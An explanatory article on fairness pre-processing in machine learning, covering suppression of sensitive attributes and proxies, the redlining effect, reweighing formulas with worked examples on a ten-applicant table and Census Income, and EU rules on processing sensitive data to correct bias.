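# Reweighing and suppressing training data for fairness, and why these methods cannot remove discrimination that comes from the learning algorithm

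## Training data that record unequal treatment, and how the inequality is measured

Fairness pre-processing techniques change the data from which a machine-learning program learns to make decisions about people, without changing the program itself. They aim to make those decisions more equal between groups, such as men and women or people of different ethnic origin. Suppression deletes the column that records a person's sex, for example, and often other columns that reveal it. Reweighing makes some records count for more than others, and resampling has a similar effect by duplicating some records and deleting others. Kamiran and Calders (2011) set out these techniques in what became their standard form in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, and wrote that users can combine them with any classifier. How well this works depends on where the unequal decisions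 come from.

### Learning from past decisions

The setting is supervised classification. Suppose an employment bureau keeps records of past applicants. Each record contains features, such as the person's highest degree and the type of job applied for, and a label, which here is whether a company hired the person. A learning algorithm, or learner, uses these records to produce a model, which is a rule that predicts the label from the features. The bureau can then apply the model to applicants whose outcome nobody knows yet. A model can do very well on the records it came from and badly on new ones, so developers set some records aside as test data before they begin. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, stress that nobody should use the test data before the model is final, since otherwise the result no longer reflects performance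 on new people.

A model can learn to discriminate from labels that record unfair decisions. In one of Kamiran and Calders' examples, companies have for years favoured white men for board positions, so a model that accurately predicts the companies' choices will favour them too. A model can also discriminate when the labels are correct. In another of their examples, a bank cannot observe whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage if the applicant lost their job. If family support correlates with ethnicity, ethnicity improves the bank's predictions. Using it then makes economic sense, but Kamiran and Calders call it ethically and legally unacceptable.

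In both cases, the developer has labelled records, a sensitive attribute S (a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, that should not determine how people fare) and a deprived group defined by S. The developer wants a classifier that is accurate on future records and discriminates little.

### The discrimination score

Kamiran and Calders measure discrimination as the favoured group's rate of favourable outcomes minus the deprived group's. They illustrate the measure with ten job applicants.

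| Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | Native | High school | Board | + |
| M | Native | University | Board | + |
| M | Native | High school | Board | + |
| M | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | + |
| M | Non-native | University | Healthcare | − |
| F | Non-native | University | Education | − |
| F | Native | High school | Education | − |
| F | Native | None | Healthcare | + |
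| F | Non-native | University | Education | − |
| F | Native | High school | Board | + |

Four of the five men got the job and two of the five women did, so the score is 4/5 − 2/5 = 0.40, or 40 percentage points. The same subtraction works on a model's predictions, written Ŷ:

score = P(Ŷ = + | S = favoured) − P(Ŷ = + | S = deprived)

Each term on the right is a selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable prediction from the model. A score of zero means equal selection rates, and a negative score means that the deprived group has the higher rate. Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that a ratio would also have been defensible (the women's rate is half the men's), but they chose the difference because it is easy to read and is the numerator of the usual statistical test for comparing two groups.

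The score ignores everything about the applicants except sex, including the type of job they applied for. In the table, all four applicants for board jobs succeeded, including the one woman. In healthcare, the one woman succeeded, as did one of the two men. The three rejected women had all applied for jobs in education, where no men applied and nobody succeeded. Job type therefore accounts for the gap, although the score cannot show whether that makes the gap fair. Kamiran and Calders say that requiring a score of zero is too strong in many cases, because a legitimate feature can explain a difference between groups, such as the number of past accidents in car insurance. They left a conditional version of the measure to future work.

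### The Census Income data

Most tests of these methods use the Census Income dataset, also called Adult. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) describes it as an extract from the 1994 US census with 48,842 people and 14 features, including age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. The label is whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 a year, and the sensitive attribute is usually sex. Kamiran and Calders counted 32,650 men and 16,192 women in the dataset and measured a discrimination score of 19.45 points in its labels. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found 48 studies that use Adult, compared with 37 for German Credit, which covers loan applicants, and 30 for COMPAS, which covers criminal defendants.

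Two features of Census Income affect any result obtained from it. The label is a person's income, so the 19.45 points measure an earnings gap across a whole economy rather than any particular employer's decisions. The threshold is also high. *Retiring Adult* (2021) places $50,000 at the 76th percentile of incomes in 1994, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model that predicts a low income for every woman will therefore be right about nearly nine in ten of them, and models trained on these data do tend to be more accurate for women, the reverse of the usual pattern. In the same paper's experiments, equalizing selection rates reduced accuracy significantly more when the threshold was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000, so the modest losses of accuracy that researchers often report on Census Income may be partly due to the choice of threshold.

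### Equal selection rates and equal error rates

Predictions with a score of zero satisfy what researchers call demographic parity. The main alternative, error-rate parity, requires the false negative rate, the false positive rate, or both to be equal across groups. The false negative rate is the share of people with a favourable label whom the model rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of people with an unfavourable label whom it accepts.

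The two criteria can conflict when groups differ in their base rate, the share of a group whose recorded label is positive. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, work through a hypothetical bank that predicts which mortgage applicants will repay on time. Of 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 repaid; of 2,000 young workers, 200 did. Three possible models give these rates:

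| Model | Group | Base rate | False negative rate | False positive rate | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Experienced | 33% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| A | Young | 10% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| B | Experienced | 33% | 30% | 30% | 43% |
| B | Young | 10% | 30% | 30% | 34% |
| C | Experienced | 33% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| C | Young | 10% | 30% | 26% | 30% |

Model B makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, so it selects more of the experienced workers, who are more likely to repay. Model C selects 30% of each group, but it accepts 26% of the young workers who will not repay and only 10% of the experienced workers who will not. Model A satisfies both criteria but is useless, because everyone has a 30% chance of selection whether or not they will repay.

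A group's selection rate is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR, where p is its base rate and FNR and FPR are its false negative and false positive rates. If two groups have the same FNR and the same FPR, their selection rates differ by (p₁ − p₂)(1 − FNR − FPR). This difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or if FNR and FPR add up to one, as they do in Model A, where the prediction carries no information about repayment.

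The choice of fairness criterion depends largely on how far the labels can be trusted. Whether somebody repaid a loan is a matter of fact, but the label in hiring data is itself an earlier decision about who was a good candidate. A model with equal error rates on hiring data only reproduces those decisions equally well for both groups. Bargh and colleagues advise caution with error-rate measures in such cases. Demographic parity, which reweighing and related methods aim for, does not require trustworthy labels. These methods can achieve it and still leave error rates further apart than before. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which includes experiments on Census Income and three other datasets, reports that existing interventions shift unfairness from one measure to another and do not improve all measures together.

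### Biased labels, proxies and the learner

Suresh and Guttag give the example of two engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's, and she reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that rates few women as suitable for a job. He also collects more data on women, but the model's ratings don't change, because it was trained on people's ratings of candidates, and more ratings from the same source contain the same prejudice.

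In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) damaged training data in controlled ways, left the test data alone, and measured the gap between groups in false negative rates. On Census Income, with logistic regression (a standard learner that adds up weighted features), women's false negative rate was 8 percentage points above men's before any damage. Removing 80% of the women from the training data raised the gap to 9 points. Relabelling one in five high-earning women as low earners raised it to 21, and relabelling all of them raised it to 55.

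Biased labels mostly do harm when the data also contain proxies, features that partly reveal the sensitive attribute. Ceccon and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict a person's sex from the other features in Census Income. Given a random man and a random woman, it correctly identified which was which 93% of the time. In two datasets with weak proxies, where the same measure for ethnicity was below 70%, even relabelling every positive record in the disadvantaged group as negative produced no statistically significant change in the gap. This is probably because a model that cannot distinguish the groups spreads the effect of the bad labels over both. Strong proxies also explain why deleting only the sensitive attribute S often leaves the disparity in place, which Kamiran and Calders call the redlining effect.

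The learner is a separate source of disparity. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) notes that learners usually minimise the total number of errors, or something close to it. This favours the majority, because learning a pattern that holds for most people lowers the total even when the pattern fails for a small group. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) states that predictions may be biased even when the data are free from bias, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) adds that choices in the design of an algorithm can amplify subtle patterns in the data. These statements are general and do not measure how much of the disparity comes from the learner in a given case. A method that repairs the data does not directly change the disparity that the learner adds.

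### Three points of intervention, and the case for changing the data

Developers can intervene at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data. In-processing changes the learner, typically by adding a penalty for unequal predictions to the quantity it minimises. Post-processing adjusts the finished model's decisions, for instance by giving each group its own cut-off score. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, writes that pre-processing allows the widest choice of learners, but warns that it may destroy legitimate patterns and often lacks strong guarantees about how much accuracy is lost. In-processing typically gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness but ties the developer to one type of model. Post-processing avoids retraining but may make predictions worse.

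Kamiran and Calders chose pre-processing and sought the most accurate classifier among those with a discrimination score of zero. They measured accuracy against the recorded labels, even though those labels may reflect prejudice. They acknowledged that this is debatable, but argued that any alternative requires guessing which labels are wrong, and that the evaluation would then favour methods based on the same guess.

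This choice means that fairness limits measured accuracy from the outset. If a model accepts six of the ten applicants in the table and has a score of zero, it must accept three men and three women. That contradicts at least one man's label and one woman's, so its measured accuracy cannot exceed 80%. By Kamiran and Calders' general formula, a perfect classifier on Census Income would lose about 8.6 percentage points of accuracy if its score were reduced to zero. Real models can lose less, since some of the predictions that change were already wrong.

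They also assumed that the model should not use S when it makes a prediction. The learner may use S during training, but a decision that depends on a person's sex would defeat the purpose and could expose the decision-maker to legal claims of reverse discrimination. This rules out separate cut-offs for men and women. Finally, they required the overall share of favourable predictions to stay close to the share in the labels, because banks have a limited number of loans to give and universities a limited number of places. This requirement also excludes a model that predicts a low income for everybody in Census Income, which would have a discrimination score of exactly zero and be right about 76% of the time.

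Their argument for the approach as a whole is that when a classifier learns from discrimination-free data, "it is likely that its predictions will be (more) discrimination-free ...". Reweighing, for example, weights each combination of group and label so that the score in the weighted training data is exactly zero. They tested the argument on unaltered held-out records and reported that the results confirmed it.

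Kamiran and Calders infer a property of the model from a property of the data, although a learning algorithm comes between the two. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) gives some reason to doubt that this inference always holds. It examines training data selected by a biased decision-maker and finds that whether an algorithm inherits the bias depends on the form of the bias and on how the training proceeds. That result assumes accurate labels, so it does not carry over directly to records like the employment bureau's. The following sections test the inference on such records, starting with the simplest change to the data, which is to remove the sensitive attribute.

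## Removing the sensitive attribute and its proxies

The most obvious way to stop a model from using the sensitive attribute S is to leave it out of the data. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, and Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, describes it as the "still dominant paradigm". Suppression goes further and also removes proxies. Kamiran and Calders describe a procedure that amounts to four steps:

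1. Delete S.
2. Rank the other attributes by how strongly they correlate with S.
3. Delete the top k attributes in the ranking.
4. Train any learner on what remains.

The procedure has no rule for choosing k. Kamiran and Calders used suppression as a baseline for their other methods and trained a series of classifiers, each with one more attribute removed.

Suppose that a model for the ten job applicants from the previous section can use only one feature. The best choice is job type, because a model that accepts everyone who applied for board or healthcare jobs agrees with nine of the ten labels. This model accepts all five men and two of the five women, so its discrimination score is 60 points, compared with 40 in the labels. Deleting sex from the data leaves the score at 60, because the model did not use it.

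Suppression deletes job type next because it is also the attribute most closely associated with sex: only women applied for jobs in education. The best remaining features are ethnicity and highest degree. Either one gives a model that agrees with eight labels and has a score of zero for sex. But if the learner uses ethnicity, the model accepts all six natives and rejects all four non-natives, which is the largest possible disparity between ethnic groups.

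### The redlining effect

The redlining effect takes its name from US lenders who refused loans to whole neighbourhoods and so excluded Black applicants without asking about race. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, give a minimal example. A feature X influences both the outcome Y and the sensitive attribute S, each with its own independent random noise:

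Y = X + ε₁

S = X + ε₂

For simplicity, S is a number here. Among people with the same X, S carries no information about Y, because only noise is left. The best prediction of Y is therefore X, and deleting S doesn't change it. The predictions still correlate with S, because both depend on X. If X and the two noise terms each have a variance of 1, the correlation with S is 0.5 for Y and about 0.71 for the predictions. The predictions correlate more strongly with S because they leave out the noise in Y.

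In Kamishima and colleagues' terms, deleting S corresponds to conditional independence (no link between prediction and S among people with the same X), whereas demographic parity requires unconditional independence. They also describe a real case in which searches for first names more common among people of African descent brought up more advertisements that mentioned arrest records. The advertising system did not deliberately use race, but it optimised for clicks, and the names acted as a proxy for race.

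### How the effect of S moves to a proxy

In Kamishima and colleagues' example, S has no effect of its own. When it does have one, deleting S shifts part of that effect onto the proxies, and linear regression shows how much. Suppose that pay depends on years of experience x and on sex s, which is 1 for men and 0 for women:

y = b₀ + b₁x + βs + e

Here e is random noise and β is the extra pay that men receive for the same experience. Let pay be in thousands of dollars, with b₀ = 20, b₁ = 1 and β = 4. Half the employees are men. Men have 12 years of experience on average and women 8, and the variance of x across all employees is 16. Men then earn $8,000 more than women on average, $4,000 because of their experience and $4,000 because of their sex.

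If a developer deletes s and fits pay to experience alone, the estimated value of a year of experience becomes

b₁ + β · Cov(x, s) / Var(x) = 1 + 4 × 1/16 = 1.25

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Experience now counts for more than it should because more experience also indicates that someone is a man. The predicted gap between men and women is 1.25 × 4 = 5. Of the 4 that men received for being men, 1 remains and now looks like a reward for experience.

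The general result is simple. With D for the difference in average experience and ρ for the correlation between x and s, the predicted gap is

b₁D + β with s in the model, and b₁D + ρ²β without it.

Deleting S therefore removes a share 1 − ρ² of its direct effect and none of the gap that comes from x. With several features, ρ² becomes the share of the variation in S that they explain together. If they explain all of it, deleting S does not reduce the gap.

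The new coefficient also affects people within each group. A man with 4 years of experience has an expected salary of 28, but the model without s predicts 24.5. A woman with 16 years has an expected salary of 36, but the model predicts 39.5. Women whose careers are more typical for women benefit much less.

Deleting S can even widen the gap. If β were −2, so that men earned less than women with the same experience, the full model would predict a gap of 4 − 2 = 2, because the s term would offset part of the difference due to experience. The model without s would predict a gap of 4 − 0.5 = 3.5.

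### Results on four datasets

Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of questions about their attributes, on four datasets with and without S. These are the discrimination scores of its predictions, in percentage points:

| Dataset | With S | Without S | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 11.09 | 9.32 | −1.77 |
| Census Income | 16.48 | 16.65 | +0.17 |
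| Communities and Crimes | 40.14 | 38.07 | −2.07 |
| Dutch census, 2001 | 34.91 | 17.92 | −16.99 |

In the first three datasets, deleting S made little difference. Census Income records whether somebody is a husband or a wife, which reveals the sex of most married people. On that dataset, deleting sex had much the same effect on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the labels of the seven most similar people, as on the tree. The classifier's score was 17.93 with sex and only slightly lower without it. Communities and Crimes describes 1,994 US communities. S is based on the Black share of the population, and the label is based on the level of violent crime. The dataset's 122 attributes provide many ways to infer S.

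The small rise on Census Income may come from the offsetting effect just described or from chance. It amounts to changed predictions for about 28 of the 16,192 women, and the paper reports no margin of error. Decision trees are also sensitive to small changes in the data, because each split depends on the earlier ones.

Kamiran and Calders do not explain why the Dutch score fell by half. In that dataset, the label is whether a person has a high-level occupation, and S is sex. The other attributes include age, household position, household size, education, economic activity and marital status. Judging by their names, none of them identifies sex as directly as "husband" or "wife" does. The regression result suggests that the score fell because sex had a large effect of its own on the tree's predictions and the remaining attributes were too weakly related to sex to replace it. Even so, a gap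 of almost 18 points remained.

### Removing the proxies as well

On Census Income, Kamiran and Calders found that each further deletion typically lowered both discrimination and accuracy. They show the intermediate results only on a graph. With all the attributes, the tree had an accuracy of about 86.05% and a discrimination score of 16.48. With no attributes left, a model can only predict a low income for everyone, which lowers accuracy by about ten percentage points, to 76%, and discrimination to zero. Almost every combination of a learner with reweighing or one of their other methods was at least as accurate as suppression and no more discriminatory.

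One drawback of suppression is that it also removes the other information a proxy usually carries. For example, deleting occupation removes some information about a person's sex, but also a lot of information about their income.

The ranking can miss proxies because it considers attributes one at a time. Suppose ten attributes are uncorrelated with one another and each has a correlation of 0.3 with S. None stands out in the ranking, but together they explain 10 × 0.3² = 90% of the variation in S. A better test is to train a classifier to predict S from all the remaining attributes.

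Ceccon and colleagues used such a classifier to study when removing proxies helps. They deleted the feature most correlated with S, retrained, and repeated this until the classifier did no better than chance. At each stage they biased the training labels, as in the experiment described earlier. On Census Income, the fewer proxies remained, the less these biased labels widened the gap in false negative rates. The same happened on Folktables, a newer set of census data, but the improvement was smaller because its proxies were weaker to begin with.

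This is good evidence for suppression where labels are biased and proxies are strong, but it does not mean that the bias is gone. On Folktables, biased labels for one group lowered the true positive rate for both groups, so some of the equality came from worse predictions for the advantaged group.

Some data, such as images, also have no columns to delete. Ceccon and colleagues' classifier could distinguish men's chest X-rays from women's more than 99% of the time. The information about sex is spread across each image, so a developer would have to use a different kind of pre-processing that transforms the images into a representation without it.

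### Unequal effects on groups

Deleting a feature can reduce accuracy even when the feature adds no information. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, studied linear models with more features than training examples. Many such models fit the training data perfectly, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

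Suppose the true rule is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and another feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = z₃ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. The learner fits it with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Without s, it gives z₁ a weight of 2 and the other two features a weight of 0, because both are 0 in the example. With s, it gives z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Substituting the formula for s turns this model into 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, which has the correct weight on z₂ but a weight of −2 instead of 2 on z₃. Deleting s therefore makes predictions less accurate for people who differ mainly in z₂ and more accurate for those who differ mainly in z₃.

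Khani and Liang found a similar pattern in photographs of celebrities. They trained a small neural network on 1,000 labelled examples to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, with and without a feature that recorded earrings. They averaged its accuracy over 50 runs:

| Person is wearing | Share of photos | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
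| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All photos | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Average accuracy fell by one point, but accuracy rose by 26 points for one group and fell by 11 for another. The feature had improved predictions for people who fit the usual association between earrings and lipstick and worsened them for those who did not. In this case, deleting the feature helped the groups with the lowest accuracy.

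In a third experiment, Khani and Liang removed 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", from online comments before training a model to detect toxic ones. The largest gap between terms in how often the model detected toxic comments fell from 70.1 to 28.4 percentage points. For comments that mentioned "gay", the model became 19 points more accurate on harmless ones and 40 points less accurate on toxic ones, so gay users would see fewer harmless comments flagged but more abuse missed. Khani and Liang noticed that some of the labels were biased. For example, a comment saying only that a user was gay was marked as toxic. Part of the measured loss in accuracy may therefore come from the model no longer matching bad labels.

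Deleting one feature can also make a model rely more on another. In the linear setting, suppose that one ordinary feature and two proxies all equal 1 in the only training example, and y = 2. The learner gives each feature a weight of 2/3. Deleting one proxy raises the weight on the other to 1. In the celebrity photographs, removing hair colour as a feature made a model depend more on earrings, and its accuracy for people who wore only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Deleting the top k proxies is therefore likely to make a model rely more on the next one in the ranking.

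These effects of small training sets fade with more data. Khani and Liang found that the difference between the models with and without the extra feature shrank as they added training examples. Census Income has far more records than features, so omitted-variable bias matters more there.

### Using S to remove its influence

In the pay example, a developer can remove the effect of sex by first measuring it. She fits the model with s included, which gives the correct values b₁ = 1 and β = 4. When making predictions, she replaces everyone's s with the average, 0.5, so predicted pay is 22 + x. A year of experience is again worth 1, and the remaining gap of 4 comes entirely from experience. She needs s for training but not for prediction. If she had deleted it before training, she would have seen only the slope of 1.25 and could not have told how much of it was due to sex. This correction depends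 on the regression having the right form, and it treats differences in experience as legitimate.

Equal average predictions are harder to achieve when the model cannot use S at prediction time. If experience is the only feature, the averages for men and women can be equal only if the model ignores experience. A model that could use s could still take experience into account and add 4 to every woman's prediction. With more features, a model that cannot use s can raise women's predictions by giving more weight to characteristics that are more common among women. This also benefits men who have those characteristics and does nothing for women who lack them. A rule against using S in decisions therefore makes unequal treatment by group indirect and less precise, but does not prevent it. Kamiran and Calders recognised this drawback and described classifiers with separate cut-offs for each group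 as a theoretical optimum that their own methods could approach but not beat.

S can influence a model's predictions even when it is not one of the model's inputs. Khani and Liang trained a model with the extra feature s, used it to label a large number of new examples, and then trained a second model on those labels without s. In their linear setting, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first because it has learned to reconstruct s from the other features.

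### The law on holding sensitive data

A developer can delete S just before training and keep a copy elsewhere, but an organisation that never collects S cannot rank attributes by their correlation with it, and so cannot carry out suppression. It also cannot calculate a discrimination score to find out whether there is a problem. It may still be liable under laws such as Australia's Sex Discrimination Act of 1984, cited by Kamiran and Calders, which also covers less favourable treatment because of a "characteristic that appertains generally to persons of the sex" in question.

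In Europe, however, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle bans the use of special categories of data, which include ethnicity, religion and sexual preference but not sex or age. IAPP's *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination* points out that an organisation that wants to test its system for ethnic discrimination may not know its applicants' ethnicity. The ban reflects a belief that collecting such data makes discrimination more likely. Future of Privacy Forum's *Workplace Discrimination and Equal Opportunity* argues that recruiters and managers can often see a person's ethnic background anyway, and that only recorded data can reveal whether they discriminate.

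The EU's AI Act contains an exception for correcting bias. Article 10(5) originally limited it to providers (the developers) of high-risk systems, a category that includes systems used in employment and education. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to deployers of high-risk systems (the organisations that use them) and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The regulation's preamble gives the example of risk-scoring tools for public permits, which can shut some groups out of public services. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a.

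According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations may process special categories of data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The organisation must limit re-use, apply strong security measures such as pseudonymisation, control and document access, and keep the data from other parties. It must record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. For deployers and for systems outside the high-risk category, the text permits using the data to detect and correct bias but does not require it, and the bias must be likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

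The European Commission had proposed requiring only that processing be "necessary". In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the standard at "strictly necessary", the National Law Review reports. The Council and the Parliament both insisted on this higher standard, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The same amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, but providers may use the exception earlier to prepare.

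US rules are less uniform. Rieke, Bogen and Ahmed (2020), in *Awareness in Practice*, examined employment, credit and health care and found that the law requires some companies to collect sensitive data but not others.

Article 4a allows an organisation to use ethnicity to correct a model's training data and then leave it out of the finished model, as reweighing does. The duty to delete the ethnicity data makes later checks harder. If the organisation retrains the model on new records a year later, the bias may return, and it will have to obtain the data again to detect the bias.

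## Reweighing and resampling the training data

Reweighing keeps every feature and label unchanged and adjusts only how much each record counts during training. The method first appeared in *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), a workshop paper on finding accurate models whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute. AIF360, an open-source toolkit of fairness methods, implements the later version by Kamiran and Calders.

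### The weight formula

Suppose that the training data contain n records. Write n(s) for the number of people in group s, n(c) for the number with label c, and n(s,c) for the number with both. If group and label were independent, a share n(s)/n × n(c)/n of all records would have both, which is n(s)·n(c)/n records. The weight is this expected count divided by the observed count:

W(s,c) = n(s)·n(c) / (n·n(s,c))

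Five of the ten job applicants are women and six of the ten got the job, so independence would give 5 × 6/10 = 3 successful women. There are only two, so each receives a weight of 3/2 = 1.5. The other weights follow in the same way:

| Applicants | Observed | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful women | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Rejected women | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Successful men | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
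| Rejected men | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The four successful men now have a total weight of 4 × 0.75 = 3, out of 5 for all the men. The two successful women have a total weight of 2 × 1.5 = 3, also out of 5. The weighted acceptance rate is therefore 60% for both sexes, and the discrimination score in the data falls from 40 points to zero.

The formula is equivalent to W(s,c) = P(c) / P(c|s), the label's share of all records divided by its share of the group's records. In Census Income, about 24% of all people have a high income, compared with about 30% of men and 11% of women. High-earning women therefore get a weight of about 2.2 and low-earning women 0.85, while high-earning men get 0.79 and low-earning men 1.09. The counts of these four groups determine the weights, so the developer has nothing to tune.

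With more than one sensitive attribute, the developer can treat each combination of attributes as a group. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives the number of distinct weights as 2^(k + 1) for k two-valued attributes and a two-valued label, so sex and ethnicity together need eight. As attributes are added, small datasets soon have no records for some combinations of group and label. None of the ten applicants is a successful non-native woman or a rejected native man. The formula divides by zero for both combinations, and no weight can raise the acceptance rate of non-native women above 0% because there is no successful record to weight.

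Balancing the data for sex alone can make them less balanced for ethnicity. With the weights in the table, the acceptance rate rises from 83% to 89% for natives and falls from 25% to 18% for non-natives. This happens because both successful women, who now count for more, are native, and the rejected man, who now counts double, is non-native.

### What the weights change and what they preserve

The weighted count of any combination of group and label is its observed count times its weight:

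n(s,c) · W(s,c) = n(s)·n(c)/n

Three properties follow from this equation, provided that every combination occurs at least once.

Group and label are independent in the weighted data. The total weight of group s is the sum of n(s)·n(c)/n over the labels, which is n(s), so label c makes up n(c)/n of the weight in every group. The discrimination score is therefore exactly zero.

The overall rate of favourable labels stays the same, because adding up n(s)·n(c)/n over the groups gives n(c), the original number of records with that label. This fits Kamiran and Calders' requirement for the overall share of favourable predictions.

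Reweighing also leaves each group's total weight equal to its size, as the first proof showed. Women make up a third of the records in Census Income and a third of the total weight after reweighing. If a group is 2% of the data, errors on its members still contribute only about 2% of the loss that the learner minimises, so a learner that fits small groups poorly is penalised no more for it than before.

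A developer who wants both sexes to count equally can multiply every weight by n/(2n(s)), a factor that the standard reweighing formula does not include. The factor is the same for everyone in a group, so group and label remain independent, and the overall rate of favourable labels does not change.

Unequal weights also make the data less informative. Survey statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would estimate an average about as precisely:

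effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the ten applicants, the weights sum to 10 and their squares to 12.08, so the effective sample size is 10²/12.08, or about 8.3. Much of the drop from ten comes from the one rejected man. He now accounts for 40% of the men's total weight, and he is the only evidence of how rejected men differ from successful ones. If the company rejected him for an unusual reason, reweighing doubles the influence of that reason.

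The loss of effective sample size hardly matters in large datasets with moderate weights. With the rates above, the effective size of Census Income falls from 48,842 records to about 45,600. The loss is proportionally greater for women, whose 16,192 records become equivalent to about 13,800, because the few high-earning women have the largest weights.

### How learners use the weights

Kamiran and Calders write that the weights can be used directly in any method "based on frequency counts". Such a method adds up the records' weights instead of counting the records.

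A naive Bayes classifier is the simplest case. For each label, it starts with the label's share of all records and, for each of the applicant's features, multiplies by the share of people with that label who have that feature. It then picks the label with the larger product. Without weights, women are 33% (2/6) of the successful applicants and 75% (3/4) of the rejected ones, so being a woman counts heavily against an applicant. With weights, women are 50% of both groups (3/6 and 2/4), so sex no longer affects the result.

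The weights also change the shares for other features. Without weights, healthcare applicants are 33% of the successful and 25% of the rejected, so applying for a healthcare job counts slightly in a person's favour. With weights, they are 37.5% of the successful and 50% of the rejected, so applying for a healthcare job counts against a person. The effect reverses because the rejected man, who has double weight, applied for a healthcare job.

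Decision trees use counts to choose their splits. One common criterion is Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of favourable labels in a set of records. It is zero when all the labels are the same and largest when they are evenly divided. The gain from a split is the impurity before it minus the average impurity of the resulting subsets. Each subset counts in proportion to its number of records or, after reweighing, its total weight.

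All ten applicants together have an impurity of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, with or without weights. If the tree splits them by sex, the unweighted impurity is 0.32 for men and 0.48 for women, which averages 0.40 and gives a gain of 0.08. With weights, p is 0.6 in both subsets and the gain is zero. The same calculation for the other attributes gives:

| Attribute | Gain without weights | Gain with weights |
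|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.080 | 0 |
| Ethnicity | 0.163 | 0.239 |
| Highest degree | 0.170 | 0.244 |
| Job type | 0.347 | 0.268 |

After reweighing, splitting on sex at the first step gains the tree nothing. The gain from job type, the attribute most closely associated with sex, also falls, but job type is still the best first split. The gain from ethnicity rises, in line with the wider ethnic gap in the weighted data.

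The guarantee for sex covers only the first split, because the weights balance the data as a whole and not every subset. Among the healthcare applicants, for example, the one woman was accepted, while the two men have a weighted acceptance rate of 0.75/2.75 = 27%. If sex is available to the tree, splitting on it can therefore become useful further down.

Logistic regression and neural networks adjust their parameters to minimise a loss, instead of counting records. The loss measures how far the predictions are from the labels. To use weights, these learners multiply each record's loss by the record's weight and then add up the results, as *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* describes.

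weighted loss = Σ W(sᵢ, yᵢ) · loss(prediction for xᵢ, yᵢ)

An error on the rejected man then counts three times as much as the same error on a rejected woman. If a logistic regression's only feature is sex, its best prediction for each group is that group's own rate, which is 80% for men and 40% for women without weights, and 60% for both with them. Since the weights average one, any penalty the developer has added to keep the model simple is as strong relative to the data as it was before.

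### The shift in log-odds

With more features, the effect of the weights is easiest to see in an ideal model that uses S and the other features x to give the true probability p of a favourable label in the data. It helps to express p as odds, p/(1 − p), or as log-odds, logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)).

Consider people in the same group s with the same features x. Reweighing multiplies the favourable records among them by W(s,+) and the unfavourable ones by W(s,−), so it multiplies their odds by the ratio of the two weights. Since W(s,c) = P(c)/P(c|s), this ratio is

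W(s,+) / W(s,−) = [P(+)/P(−)] / [P(+|s)/P(−|s)]

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition. With Y = 1 for the favourable label, the log-odds of everyone in group s move by

logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | S = s)

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for logistic regression with group membership as a feature. It holds for large samples if the developer adds no penalty and the true log-odds are a weighted sum of the features. For other learners it is an approximation, possibly a poor one.

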